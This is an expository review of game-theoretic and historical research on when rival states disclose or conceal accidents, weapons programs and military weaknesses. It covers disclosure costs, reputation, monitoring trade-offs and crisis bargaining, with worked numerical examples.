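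The two frictions together reduce disclosure more than either does alone. With both a fixed cost k and doubt about whether there was an accident, the cutoff satisfies t + k = μ. At q = 0.8, a cost of 0.1 lowers the share of accidents disclosed from 50% to 39%. If k is more than half of q, nobody discloses even the mildest accident, so at q = 0.1 a cost just over 0.05 stops all voluntary disclosure.

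When states' costs of disclosure differ and B can't observe them, there is also no single cutoff, so some states admit to serious accidents while others hide milder ones. Suppose B knows that there has been an accident and that every state's cost is 0.2. States then disclose accidents with a severity of up to 0.6. Now suppose half of them have a cost of 0 and half a cost of 0.4, and B can't tell which is which. The first half disclose accidents up to about 0.72 and the second half only up to about 0.32, so the share of accidents disclosed falls from 60% to 52%. In a related result, Bertomeu and colleagues prove that when costs are normally distributed, more uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure if the average cost is low or the uncertainty is already large.

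This fits companies' behavior better than a fixed cutoff does. In 19,060 yearly observations of American-style earnings forecasts and results, managers often published bad news, which neither Verrecchia's model nor Dye's allows.

 

Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that the average disclosure cost is 1.8 times the typical spread of earnings, with a standard deviation of 4.0 times that spread. Those figures imply that disclosure benefited the manager in about a third of cases. Nobody has made such an estimate for governments, which report too few accidents to support one.

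In the general model, full disclosure can be an equilibrium even with a positive cost, as long as every sender does at least as well by bearing the cost and telling the truth as by having the receiver believe the worst. A cost of 0.2 × (1 − s) meets this condition, which is why every state disclosed in the earlier example.

Full disclosure is also possible if the worst accidents are severe enough. Suppose severity has no upper limit and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Whatever the cutoff, the hidden accidents are on average 1 unit more severe than the cutoff. A state at the cutoff therefore gains 1 by proving its accident's severity, so every state discloses if the cost of doing so is below 1. This result holds only if B knows an accident has happened. If B is unsure, states with very severe accidents can again hide among those that have had none.

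Bertomeu and colleagues also show that senders without evidence can reveal themselves by publicly wasting money. In the accident game, a state that had no accident would have to waste as much as the loss from the worst possible accident, or states that had accidents would copy it. It would then be no better off than if B had believed the worst. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on this outcome, and their preferred method of choosing among equilibria selects the one with the most silence.

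## Repeated dealings and records of honesty (from 1984)

When disclosure costs or B's doubts make silence safe, A reports a bad accident only if it fears a penalty for hiding it, and no court can impose one on a great power. But rivals trade, negotiate over weapons and exchange some scientific data year after year, and B can stop if it catches A concealing an accident. Economists worked out in the 1980s how much such a threat can enforce, mostly by studying cartels, which also have to uphold their agreements without a court. Their results apply to A and B only by analogy.

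### Future cooperation as the penalty

Let v be what cooperation with B is worth to A each year, and let δ be the share of its value that a benefit keeps if it comes a year later. If B catches A and ends all cooperation from the following year, A loses

F = δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

In the table, v is 0.5, so a year of cooperation is worth half of what A loses from the worst accident. The last column applies the reporting condition from the inspection games to that accident.

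| Discount factor (δ) | Penalty (F) | Detection probability (d) at which A reports the worst accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.02 |

A government may have a low δ because it is impatient or expects relations to break down anyway. The penalty also shrinks when rivals have few dealings with each other. If v is only 0.1 and δ is 0.9, F is 0.9, and B would have to discover more than half of all hidden accidents. If B has already imposed sanctions for other reasons, it has less left to withhold.

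Repeated dealings also make B's threat believable, although carrying it out hurts B too. Once each state expects the other to stop cooperating, neither gains by cooperating alone, so the breakdown is an equilibrium.

Many other patterns of behavior are equilibria too. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem always holds in two-player games with discounting. Roughly, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Two patient states could report every accident to each other, or they could never report accidents and never ask about them.

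### Punishing a state that hid nothing

B may also misread its evidence and mistake a small earthquake or a factory fire for an accident that A is covering up. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes this problem in a cartel whose members have agreed to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In the paper's equilibrium, the firms limit output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before returning to the agreement.

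No firm in this equilibrium ever cheats, and all of them know it, so every price war punishes them for weak demand. They must still fight these wars, because a firm could cheat safely if low prices had no consequences. Similarly, if A reports every accident, every alarm B receives is false, but B must still act on it.

False alarms weaken the penalty. Suppose that in each quiet year there is a one-in-ten chance that B sees something suspicious and ends cooperation for good. A then has less future cooperation to lose by hiding an accident. If accidents are rare enough to ignore when valuing the future,

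F = δv/(1 − 0.9δ) = 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.4

at δ = 0.9, down from 4.5. The detection probability at which A reports the worst accident rises from 0.18 to 0.30. An honest A also suffers, because it can expect only ten years of cooperation before a false alarm ends it.

B can limit the damage by suspending cooperation for a fixed time. The last column shows the value of the relationship to an honest A, which would be 5 without false alarms.

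| Length of suspension | Penalty (F) | Detection probability needed | Value of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 | 0.71 | 4.6 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| For good | 2.4 | 0.30 | 2.6 |

The best suspension is the shortest one that still gets A to report its accidents. If B discovers half of all hidden accidents, four years is enough. A permanent break would destroy almost a third of the relationship's remaining value without deterring any more concealment.

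Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that such a cartel can do as well as possible with only two levels of output, one for cooperating and one for punishing, and two sets of prices that determine when to switch. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), by the same three economists, extended the method to other games. Its main idea, "self-generation", reduces the analysis of an endless relationship to a single period. A set of future payoffs is achievable if players can reach each payoff in it through one period of behavior that suits them both, followed by another payoff from the same set. The best equilibria can then use only the extremes of that set, a result called the "bang-bang" property.

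This qualifies the advice to keep suspensions short. The blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of evidence, and that a wider range is worse at separating good behavior from bad. For example, B's sensors might produce two kinds of alarm.

| | After a hidden accident | In a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
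| Strong alarm | 30% | 1% |
| Weak alarm | 20% | 9% |

If B suspends cooperation for four years after any alarm, weak or strong, A reports its accidents and the relationship is worth 3.8. If B ignores weak alarms and suspends cooperation for eight years after a strong one, A still reports its accidents, and the relationship is worth 4.8 because a false alarm interrupts it only about once in a hundred quiet years.

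These schemes are harder to run between rival states for two reasons. All the firms in a cartel see the same price, but B's evidence is usually secret, so A can't tell an honest mistake by B from a pretext. B may also keep quiet about a concealment it has discovered. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy that waits before using its information in order to appear ignorant, so that its target behaves more openly. If B had tapped A's laboratory, it might let a small concealment pass for the same reason, and A would think that hiding accidents was safer than it is.

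The other difficulty is that when both sides believe an alarm is false, both would gain by carrying on as before. But if A expects B to forgive it every time, A no longer faces a penalty. A modest penalty agreed in advance, such as canceling one round of talks, gives the two states less reason to waive it.

### Being believed when it matters

A state that B catches in a lie may also lose something more specific than trade or talks. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that it loses the ability to persuade. States in this theory face one dispute after another, and each state privately knows how much it cares about the current one. It can claim at no cost that it will fight. If a rival calls its bluff and it backs down, other states stop believing it for some time. A state with a clean record therefore admits that it won't fight over lesser issues and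 loses them, so that others believe it when it threatens to fight over an important one. (On an online list of publications, Sartori warns of typos in the article's mathematics and recommends the appendix of a later book.)

Guisinger and Smith (2002) reach a similar conclusion in *Honest Threats*. In their model, leaders keep their word because they expect to continue benefiting from an honest record, and a reputation for strength or resolve plays no part.

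Unlike the cartel models, these theories are about states, but they concern threats, so extending them to accidents is still an inference. One difference is that if A threatens to fight, B can resist and everyone soon sees whether A was bluffing, whereas B has no such test when A is silent about accidents.

Another difference is that a threat announces what a state will do, while an accident report describes something that has already happened. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, find that this difference matters. In their model, a patient firm faces a series of customers who know what it has just announced and whether it kept its word in the past. If the firm announces its intentions, a record of keeping its word can earn it almost as much as it would get by binding itself in advance. This holds if some actions are occasionally impossible and the firm usually knows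 which ones when it makes its promise.

A reputation for truthfully reporting facts, such as this month's production costs, carries no such guarantee. In one equilibrium, the firm always supplies low quality and customers never buy, whatever it reports. Fudenberg and colleagues also note that such facts may be hard to check afterwards. Their main result still holds if the firm both reports facts and announces its intentions. A might therefore do better to combine an accident report with a promise that B can check, such as one to keep the damaged reactor shut for thirty days.

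A record of honesty would be most useful when A has to convince B that an explosion was not an attack. But that is also when the fear of losing the record does least to prevent a lie, because a state about to start a war has little use for its future credibility.

Even a well-meaning state can become less honest because it is concerned for its reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person seeking advice, but doesn't want to look biased. If this worry is strong enough, the adviser conveys no information. Similarly, a state that finds a flaw in a type of reactor its rival is building might keep quiet, because a warning would look like an attempt to slow the rival down.

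### Rare accidents and short terms in office

Serious accidents are rare, so A has few chances to build a record of honesty. Suppose an honest state reports every serious accident and an evasive one reports half of them. B initially thinks A is equally likely to be either. B expects one serious accident every ten years and would discover a fifth of those A hid. Each report doubles the odds that A is honest, but each year without a report or a discovered concealment slightly lowers them, because an evasive state has more such years. After fifty years in which A reports five accidents and B discovers no concealment, B is still only 82% sure that A is honest, whereas a single discovered concealment would prove that A is evasive.

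Few leaders can wait fifty years. A leader who has an 80% chance each year of staying in office, and who cares only about what happens before leaving, has a δ of 0.72 instead of 0.9. F falls from 4.5 to 1.3 even without false alarms, and d must reach 0.44 before the leader reports the worst accident. Slow discovery makes silence even more attractive. Even if the accident were certain to come out after three years, this leader would lose 0.85 on average by hiding it, compared with 1 by reporting it.

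Guisinger and Smith ask whether a record of honesty belongs to a country or to its leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader whom a rival catches bluffing, because a successor can start afresh. Leaders whom citizens can remove therefore have more to fear from lying, which makes their diplomacy more effective. With accidents, being hard to remove could make a leader either less honest or more so. A dictator has less to fear from citizens, but may expect to still be in power when the truth comes out, and so to suffer the loss of reputation.

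A successor may not get a fresh start, however. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about an abstract conflict and one about the United States and Iran. Respondents learned whether a country had stood firm or backed down in the past, and judged what it would do now. Its past behavior had a large effect on their judgments even if the leader had changed, about two-thirds as large as when the leader was the same. If reputations for honesty work the same way, much of the penalty for concealing an accident would fall on later governments. That would deter a leader who cares about the country's future, but not one who cares only about staying in office.

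Like most research on states' reputations, these experiments measured reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to stand firm. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes growing agreement that such reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. Historical studies offer less support. Renshon and colleagues cite one that found "massive evidence" that leaders worry about what others infer from their behavior, but little evidence that others draw those inferences. They suspect that the historical record understates the role of reputation, partly because officials seldom write down what everyone takes for granted.

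There is less evidence about honesty itself. Tingley and Walter contrast the mixed findings on toughness with Sartori's finding that governments that invested in a reputation for honesty negotiated more effectively with foreign leaders. That is encouraging, but it comes from diplomacy in general. A comparable study of accidents would be hard because nobody can count successful concealments.

### What routine notices add

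Two states can build a record of honesty faster if they also tell each other about ordinary events. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) lists confidence-building measures, agreements through which rivals try to reassure each other, among the settings where reputation matters. The advance notices of missile launches in the 1971 agreement are an early example.

Suppose A test-launches twenty missiles a year, B's radars see every launch, and an evasive state fails to announce one launch in twenty. If A announces every launch for three years, B's confidence that A is honest rises from 50% to 96%. With accident reports alone, B's confidence did not reach 96% in fifty years.

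Routine messages also give officials practice. A duty officer who uses a channel every week knows the format and who answers at the other end. An idle hotline, like the one between India and Pakistan in 2022, is easier to overlook.

The notices also help B interpret what its sensors pick up. If B knows what A's ordinary tests and shutdowns look like, it will mistake fewer of them for hidden accidents. Assuming again that an alarm ends cooperation for good, cutting the yearly chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.02 raises F from 2.4 to 3.8 and lowers the detection probability needed for A's worst accident from 0.30 to 0.21. B doesn't have to trust A for this to work, because it can compare each notice with its own observations.

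The gain in trust is more doubtful, since a state that is honest about small matters may still lie about serious ones. With F = 4.5 and d = 0.1, A reports accidents of severity up to 0.5 and hides anything worse. B could receive a hundred accurate reports of minor faults from A and never hear about a meltdown. The 96% figure depended on evasive states sometimes leaving out a launch. If they announce every launch because omitting one gains them so little, sixty accurate notices leave B's estimate at 50%.

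A dishonest state may even send accurate notices to deceive B later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) showed how someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg work through a five-round case in which a board chooses between a safe candidate and a more able one who has a two-in-three chance of being hostile to its aims. A hostile candidate does what the board wants for three rounds, does so half the time in the fourth, and betrays it in the fifth. The board learns nothing from the first three rounds, because a friendly candidate would have behaved the same way. It still benefits from them, as B would benefit from accurate notices sent by a state that meant to lie eventually.

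Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers when a government should use a means of deception, such as a double agent or a sudden change in its standard procedures. Using one usually risks exposing it, so a government may do better saving it for a more important event. A long run of accurate notices could be one such means. Axelrod also warns that leaders may be overconfident in predicting an opponent's behavior just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception.

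B can learn more from reports that were damaging for A to make. If A admits a fault of severity 0.4 that B would probably have missed, B learns that A's cutoff for hiding accidents is at least 0.4, though not whether A would admit one of 0.8.

A state that cares about its record may also choose lies that won't damage it. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) had participants play experts who made announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When the experts could build reputations, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. A later version of the paper describes people replacing detectable lies with deniable ones.

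For a government, the deniable lie is "we did not know yet" or "we are still investigating". A rule requiring a first notice within hours of an alarm, even if nobody yet knows the cause, would make these excuses harder to use. B would still need a way to find out when A's alarm went off.

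## Warnings that also inform the rival's strategy (from 1988)

A warning detailed enough to protect B also reveals what A was building, how far the work had got and where it is weak. In the models of the 1980s, revealing this harmed A regardless of what B did next. In practice, the harm depends on whether B copies the design, speeds up its own program, attacks the weak point or demands more in the next negotiation. From 1988, economists studied firms whose announcements reach a competitor as well as investors. Political scientists later found a similar problem in arms control.

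### What to leave out of a warning

Let h be the harm to itself that A averts by warning B, for example because B contains a virus before it comes back across the border. Let w be what A loses through the information the warning leaks. If silence costs A nothing, A warns when

h > s + w.

If B may find out anyway, but too late to prevent the harm, A's expected loss from silence is d(s + F). A then warns when h > s + w − d(s + F).

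Suppose a modified virus has escaped from a laboratory in A, and B runs a laboratory that does similar work. A warning would spare A a loss of 0.5, but the resulting sanctions and blame would lower its payoff by 0.3. A can choose among three versions of the warning.

| Version | Leak (w) | A's total cost (s + w) | Worth sending if h = 0.5? | Can B check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full genetic sequence and laboratory records | 0.4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
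| A bare warning to screen travelers and suspend similar experiments | 0.05 | 0.35 | Yes, if B believes it | No |
| The same warning with a fragment of the sequence, enough to build a test | 0.15 | 0.45 | Yes | Once the virus reaches B |

A's warning may be credible without evidence, because admitting the accident lowers A's payoff by 0.3. A state that has had no accident would send a false warning only if it gained more than 0.3 from B suspending its experiments. If some states would gain that much, B has to consider how common they are. Suppose precautions lower B's payoff by 0.2 but prevent a loss of 1 if the virus is real. B takes precautions only if the warning has at least a one-in-five chance of being true. If one state in ten has had an accident, B will act on a warning without evidence as long as no more than 44% of the others would lie, but if only one in a hundred has, that limit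 falls to about 4%.

A warning without the technical detail is not credible when accidents are rare and a false alarm would slow a competitor. The test in the third version restores some of that credibility at a loss A is willing to accept. If detection were more likely, even the full report could be worthwhile. With d = 0.3 and F = 0.5, A loses 0.24 on average by staying silent but only 0.2 by giving the full report.

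*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* identifies two opposing effects when a firm reveals an improvement in its production process. Learning how efficient the firm is discourages its competitor, but the competitor can also use part of what it has learned. An accident report may lack the discouraging effect, since it can show B that A has fallen behind. It can also show B which mistake to avoid.

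### When investors and a competitor read the same report

Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm that raises money through a contract its competitor can see. The contract may reveal how well the firm expects to do, and the competitor can respond. Because investors price the contract correctly on average, the firm can gain on average only through the competitor's response. Gertner and colleagues find that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximize the firm's expected profit before it pays its investors. In many cases, firms with good and bad prospects all choose the same contract, so it reveals nothing about their prospects.

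Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, studied this problem with verifiable news. Good news raises a firm's share price but may provoke an opponent into acting against the firm. In equilibrium, the firm may disclose everything it knows or only part of it.

An example with states shows why disclosure can be partial. Everyone knows that an accident has damaged A's weapons program, but only A knows how badly, and severity is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A can prove the severity publicly or say nothing. Its allies withdraw support in proportion to the severity they infer, which lowers A's payoff by that amount. B speeds up its own program if it expects a severity below 0.2, because A's program would then be nearly intact. The speedup lowers A's payoff by another 0.6.

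| Severity | A's loss if it discloses | A's loss if it is silent | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | s + 0.6 | 0.57 | Stays silent |
| 0.2 to 0.57 | s | 0.57 | Discloses |
| Above 0.57 | s | 0.57 | Stays silent |

The hidden accidents have an average severity of 0.57, so allies and B expect that severity when a state stays silent, and B does not react. States with light damage stay silent to avoid a reaction from B, even though their allies then overestimate the damage. Their silence helps the states with the gravest accidents conceal them.

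Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here if everyone takes silence to mean the worst, but A loses more under it. A's average loss from its allies' beliefs is 0.5 in both equilibria, and full disclosure adds 0.12 from B's reactions. The reasoning of Gertner and colleagues therefore favors the equilibrium with partial disclosure.

Rivalry can also lead to disclosure. In Orhun (2011), *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, an established firm knows the market demand and its own costs, and another firm is deciding whether to enter. Only a firm with high demand and high costs, the most attractive target for entry, conceals this information. All other firms disclose theirs to avoid being mistaken for it, so the potential entrant can infer from a firm's silence that its demand and costs are high. By analogy, if B would exploit only one kind of accident, such as one that had disabled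 A's air defenses, A would have a reason to disclose any other kind.

### Public and private warnings

A can't choose its audience when it publishes evidence, but it can speak to B alone or to B and others together. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a speaker with no evidence is more credible in public than in private. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each audience chooses between two actions, the better of which depends on the situation.

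In the accident version, the two situations are a grave accident and a minor one. Let v₁ be what A gains when B believes the truth about a grave accident instead of taking it for a minor one, and let v₂ be the gain when B believes the truth about a minor accident. Define u₁ and u₂ in the same way for the other audience. A negative number means that A would rather lie. B can believe a private message if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and the same test applies to u₁ and u₂ for the other audience. A public statement is credible if

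v₁ + u₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + u₂ ≥ 0.

The table gives an example of each of Farrell and Gibbons's five cases. In each sum, the first number is for B and the second is for the other audience.

| Case | Gain from truth, grave accident | Gain from truth, minor accident | Who can believe A in private | Is a public statement credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Both | Yes |
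| One-sided discipline | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Only the other audience | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | −1 + 3 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Only B | No |
| No communication | −2 − 1 = −3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Neither | No |

One-sided discipline could arise when the other audience is A's own population. A would like to hide a grave accident from B, but it loses more if its citizens don't evacuate. B can therefore believe an evacuation order broadcast to A's citizens, even though it couldn't believe the same warning from A's ambassador.

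Mutual discipline can arise when the other audience is an ally that might send emergency aid. A always wants B to think the accident was minor, to avoid sanctions, and always wants the ally to think it was grave, so neither could believe what A said in private. When A speaks to both at once, any lie that helps it with one hurts it with the other, so A does better by telling the truth.

In the subversion case, A wants to be honest with B, perhaps to avoid a war, but an admission at home could bring down the government. B can then believe a message sent over a hotline but not a public statement. Farrell and Gibbons give summit meetings as another example, since leaders who had to negotiate entirely in public might only posture.

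Farrell and Gibbons expect that speakers will often choose whichever setting allows honest talk. The exception is a speaker who does better by revealing nothing. In the mutual discipline example, suppose that if A says nothing, B is too unsure to impose sanctions and the ally sends aid to be safe. A then gets 3 whether the accident is grave or minor, compared with 2 from a credible public statement, so it prefers to stay silent.

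*A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) gives the speaker three possible types instead of two. In some cases, the speaker can credibly inform both audiences in private but can say nothing credible in public, which cannot happen in Farrell and Gibbons's model. A government with several kinds of accident to describe may therefore need a private channel more often than their model implies.

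*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory study by Battaglini and Makarov, found that speakers conveyed more information in games where theory allowed honest communication. It also found clear evidence that a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first. These results support the general mechanism, though a laboratory can't show how a government weighs its citizens against a rival.

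### Monitoring that reveals too much

A state whose word isn't credible could let B inspect the site, but the inspection might also reveal military secrets. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry into the missile India misfired in 2022. Such an inquiry might have shown Pakistani officers how India stores and launches its missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem directly for states, although its subject is agreements to limit weapons.

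One state in the model can secretly build weapons, and the other can respond by building its own or by attacking. Both would save money under an agreement, but monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state complies, without revealing so much that the second would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states don't reach an agreement.

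In a simple version based on the accident game with F = 4, A reports the worst accident if the probability d that B would detect a concealment is at least 0.2. Suppose a monitoring agreement is worth 0.5 to B, and B could gain g × d by using its inspectors' findings against A. If g is 1, A reports and B keeps the agreement for any d between 0.2 and 0.5. If g is 4, B would break the agreement at any d above 0.125, so no level of inspection is both high enough for A to report and low enough for B to keep the agreement.

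Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored state could accept inspections thorough enough to catch any cheating. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why agreements fail. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm, as rivals usually can.

Their most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programs and protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state that has had no accident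 could refuse an inspection for similar reasons, so B should be careful about treating a refusal as an admission.

The danger can also come from what an ally would learn. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and would have seen that Britain could not honor it. Governments did agree to limit battleships, which foreign spies could count without permission.

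The American and Soviet negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles agreed on inspections that limited what each side could learn about the other's weapons. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Under the narrower inspections, a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. States that agree to report accidents could look for similar devices, such as an instrument that confirms a radiation release but doesn't record which fuel the reactor used.

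How often such a device is possible depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and when it is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors then have to look more closely, and at places that hold more secrets. A third party could inspect and report only whether the rules had been kept, but both states would have to trust it, and the monitored state would have to believe that its rival had no spies among the inspectors.

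Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The superpowers had other reasons to arm, so the cases don't show that the trade-off caused this spending. But the documents show that officials in several governments worried about the trade-off, which makes it hard to dismiss as purely theoretical.

### When another state finds out first

In the models so far, A decides what B learns. But a third state may detect the accident and have to decide whether to tell anyone. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), ask why a state that supports a rule would hide another state's violation of it. Their model concerns nuclear weapons programs.

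A may violate the rule, and only an enforcer, such as the United States, can see whether it has. The enforcer can publish the evidence and threaten punishment, or it can keep quiet. B then decides whether to violate the rule too. Publicity could lead B to do so, either because A's weapons threaten B directly or because B concludes that violations are common and carry little stigma.

Suppose B gains 1 by complying if A also complies, but loses 2 by complying if A has secretly armed. B then complies as long as it puts the chance of a hidden violation below one in three. Published proof of a violation raises that chance to 100%, so B arms unless the enforcer can force A to back down. The enforcer should therefore publish its proof if it can force A to back down, but does better to keep quiet if it can't.

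The enforcer's silence reassures B only while B is unsure of A's motives or the enforcer's power. If B knew both, it could infer that the silence was hiding something. Silence is more reassuring if the enforcer can reverse some violations, because B knows the enforcer would have published those. If the enforcer can reverse none, B stays calm only if the initial chance that A is determined to arm is below one in three. If it can reverse half, that threshold rises to one in two.

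Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with declassified American records on 13 cases, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately.

| What American officials expected | What the United States did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The program would continue and others might follow | Concealed what it knew | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| The program would continue but others were unlikely to follow | Publicized it | Argentina, Brazil |
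| Pressure would probably stop the program | Publicized it | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Algeria, Iraq from 1990 |

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that pressure wouldn't make it give the weapon up. Officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own bombs. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and the two governments agreed to keep the program secret. In 1975 American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear program and expected pressure to work. They alerted nuclear suppliers and leaked the news to the press, and South Korea suspended the program the following year.

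Concealment can also mean playing down an event that everyone has seen. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. American intelligence expected India to build weapons secretly, but the State Department told its embassy to keep the public response "low-key."

Carnegie and Carson argue against the alternative explanation that Washington was protecting its friends, since India and Iraq weren't allies and the United States exposed South Korea, an ally. They accept that friendship may have mattered in Pakistan's case. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the question, but the records of officials weighing how other countries would react are good evidence that the mechanism was at work.

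For accidents, the argument implies that B's chance of discovering A's accident depends on both its own sensors and what third states choose to share. A third state might stay quiet for fear that B would retaliate, or that news of one hidden accident would make others less willing to report theirs. It would have less excuse for silence than in the nuclear cases if the accident was still spreading, because people in B would miss a warning they could use. It could tell B privately, but that would risk revealing how it knew.

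Repeated concealment also weakens the enforcer. Carnegie and Carson don't solve a full repeated game, but they suggest that if B keeps receiving independent hints of violations, it will eventually stop trusting the enforcer's silence. B may then arm even when nobody has broken the rule. In the same way, A could face sanctions for an accident that never happened.

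## Hiding weakness from an opponent in a crisis (from 1995)

A state in a dispute with its rival has another reason to hide an accident. If the accident has disabled its missiles or radars, the rival can learn from an admission that it can demand more. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why states hide such facts even when doing so can start a war that neither side wants. The theories in this section are about states but don't include accidents, so applying them to accidents is an inference.

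War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both should prefer some peaceful settlement. For example, suppose two people can either split $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. The gamble is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon asked why rational governments might still fight, and found two main reasons. They may not trust each other to keep to a settlement, or they may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

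### What an admission costs

States A and B dispute something worth 1, such as the fishing rights in a stretch of sea. A war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. At full strength, A would win with probability 0.5, so it expects 0.4 from a war and accepts any offer at least that large. After an accident that disables some of its weapons, A would win with probability 0.4, so it accepts 0.3. B makes one offer, and if A refuses it, they fight.

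B offers A 0.3 if A admits the accident and 0.4 if B believes A is healthy. Admitting the accident therefore lowers the offer by 0.1, and this loss plays the same role as s in the basic game. With a detection probability of 0.2, A would admit the accident only if the penalty for concealment were at least 0.4.

If A says nothing, B has to choose an offer without knowing which A it faces.

| B's offer | A has had an accident | A is healthy |
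|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 |
| 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.7 | A fights, B gets 0.4 |

Write π for the probability B gives to an accident after A's silence. The lower offer is better for B if

0.7π + 0.4(1 − π) > 0.6,

which means that π is above 2/3. Below that level, B offers 0.4 and a weakened A gains 0.1 by keeping quiet. Above it, B offers 0.3 and a healthy A fights.

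A can't solve the problem by saying it is healthy, because a weakened A would say so too. Fearon proves that in a game like this one, statements that don't themselves affect payoffs don't change the terms the uninformed state proposes or the risk of war, as long as that state doesn't choose its proposal at random.

### How concealment harms a state with nothing to hide

B needs some evidence to become that suspicious. Suppose a satellite photographs smoke over one of A's missile bases, and such smoke means a disabling accident eight times out of ten. Of 1,000 states in A's position, 800 are weaker than they look. If they all stay silent, B offers 0.3 to everyone, and the 200 healthy states go to war. If 500 of the 800 admitted their accidents, only 300 of the 500 silent states would be weak, so B's suspicion would fall to 60%. B would then offer the silent states 0.4, and nobody would fight.

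The healthy states fight because weakened states usually conceal their accidents. But without a penalty for concealment or a reward for reporting, a weakened state gains nothing by admitting an accident, since it gets 0.3 if it does and either 0.3 or 0.4 if it doesn't.

In this version of the game, B bears the loss from such a war. A healthy A gets 0.4 whether it accepts the higher offer or fights, while B gets 0.6 if A accepts and 0.4 if they fight. A healthy A would also lose from war if a settlement gave it part of what peace saves. If two states that knew each other's strength split those savings evenly, a healthy A would get 0.5 from a settlement, so it would lose 0.1 if B mistook it for a weakened state and they fought.

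Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find a similar danger in secret arms programs. If both sides can see every military investment, the threat of preventive war deters large shifts in power and peace holds. But if a state can hide its investments, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

A healthy state could try to end the suspicion. Proving that no accident happened is hard, but in a crisis A only has to prove that its weapons work. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes how easy such proof can be. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison in Kentucky whose commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. A could similarly launch a test missile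 from the base where the satellite detected smoke. If every healthy state can do this, B will assume that a state that doesn't is weak, as in the unraveling argument.

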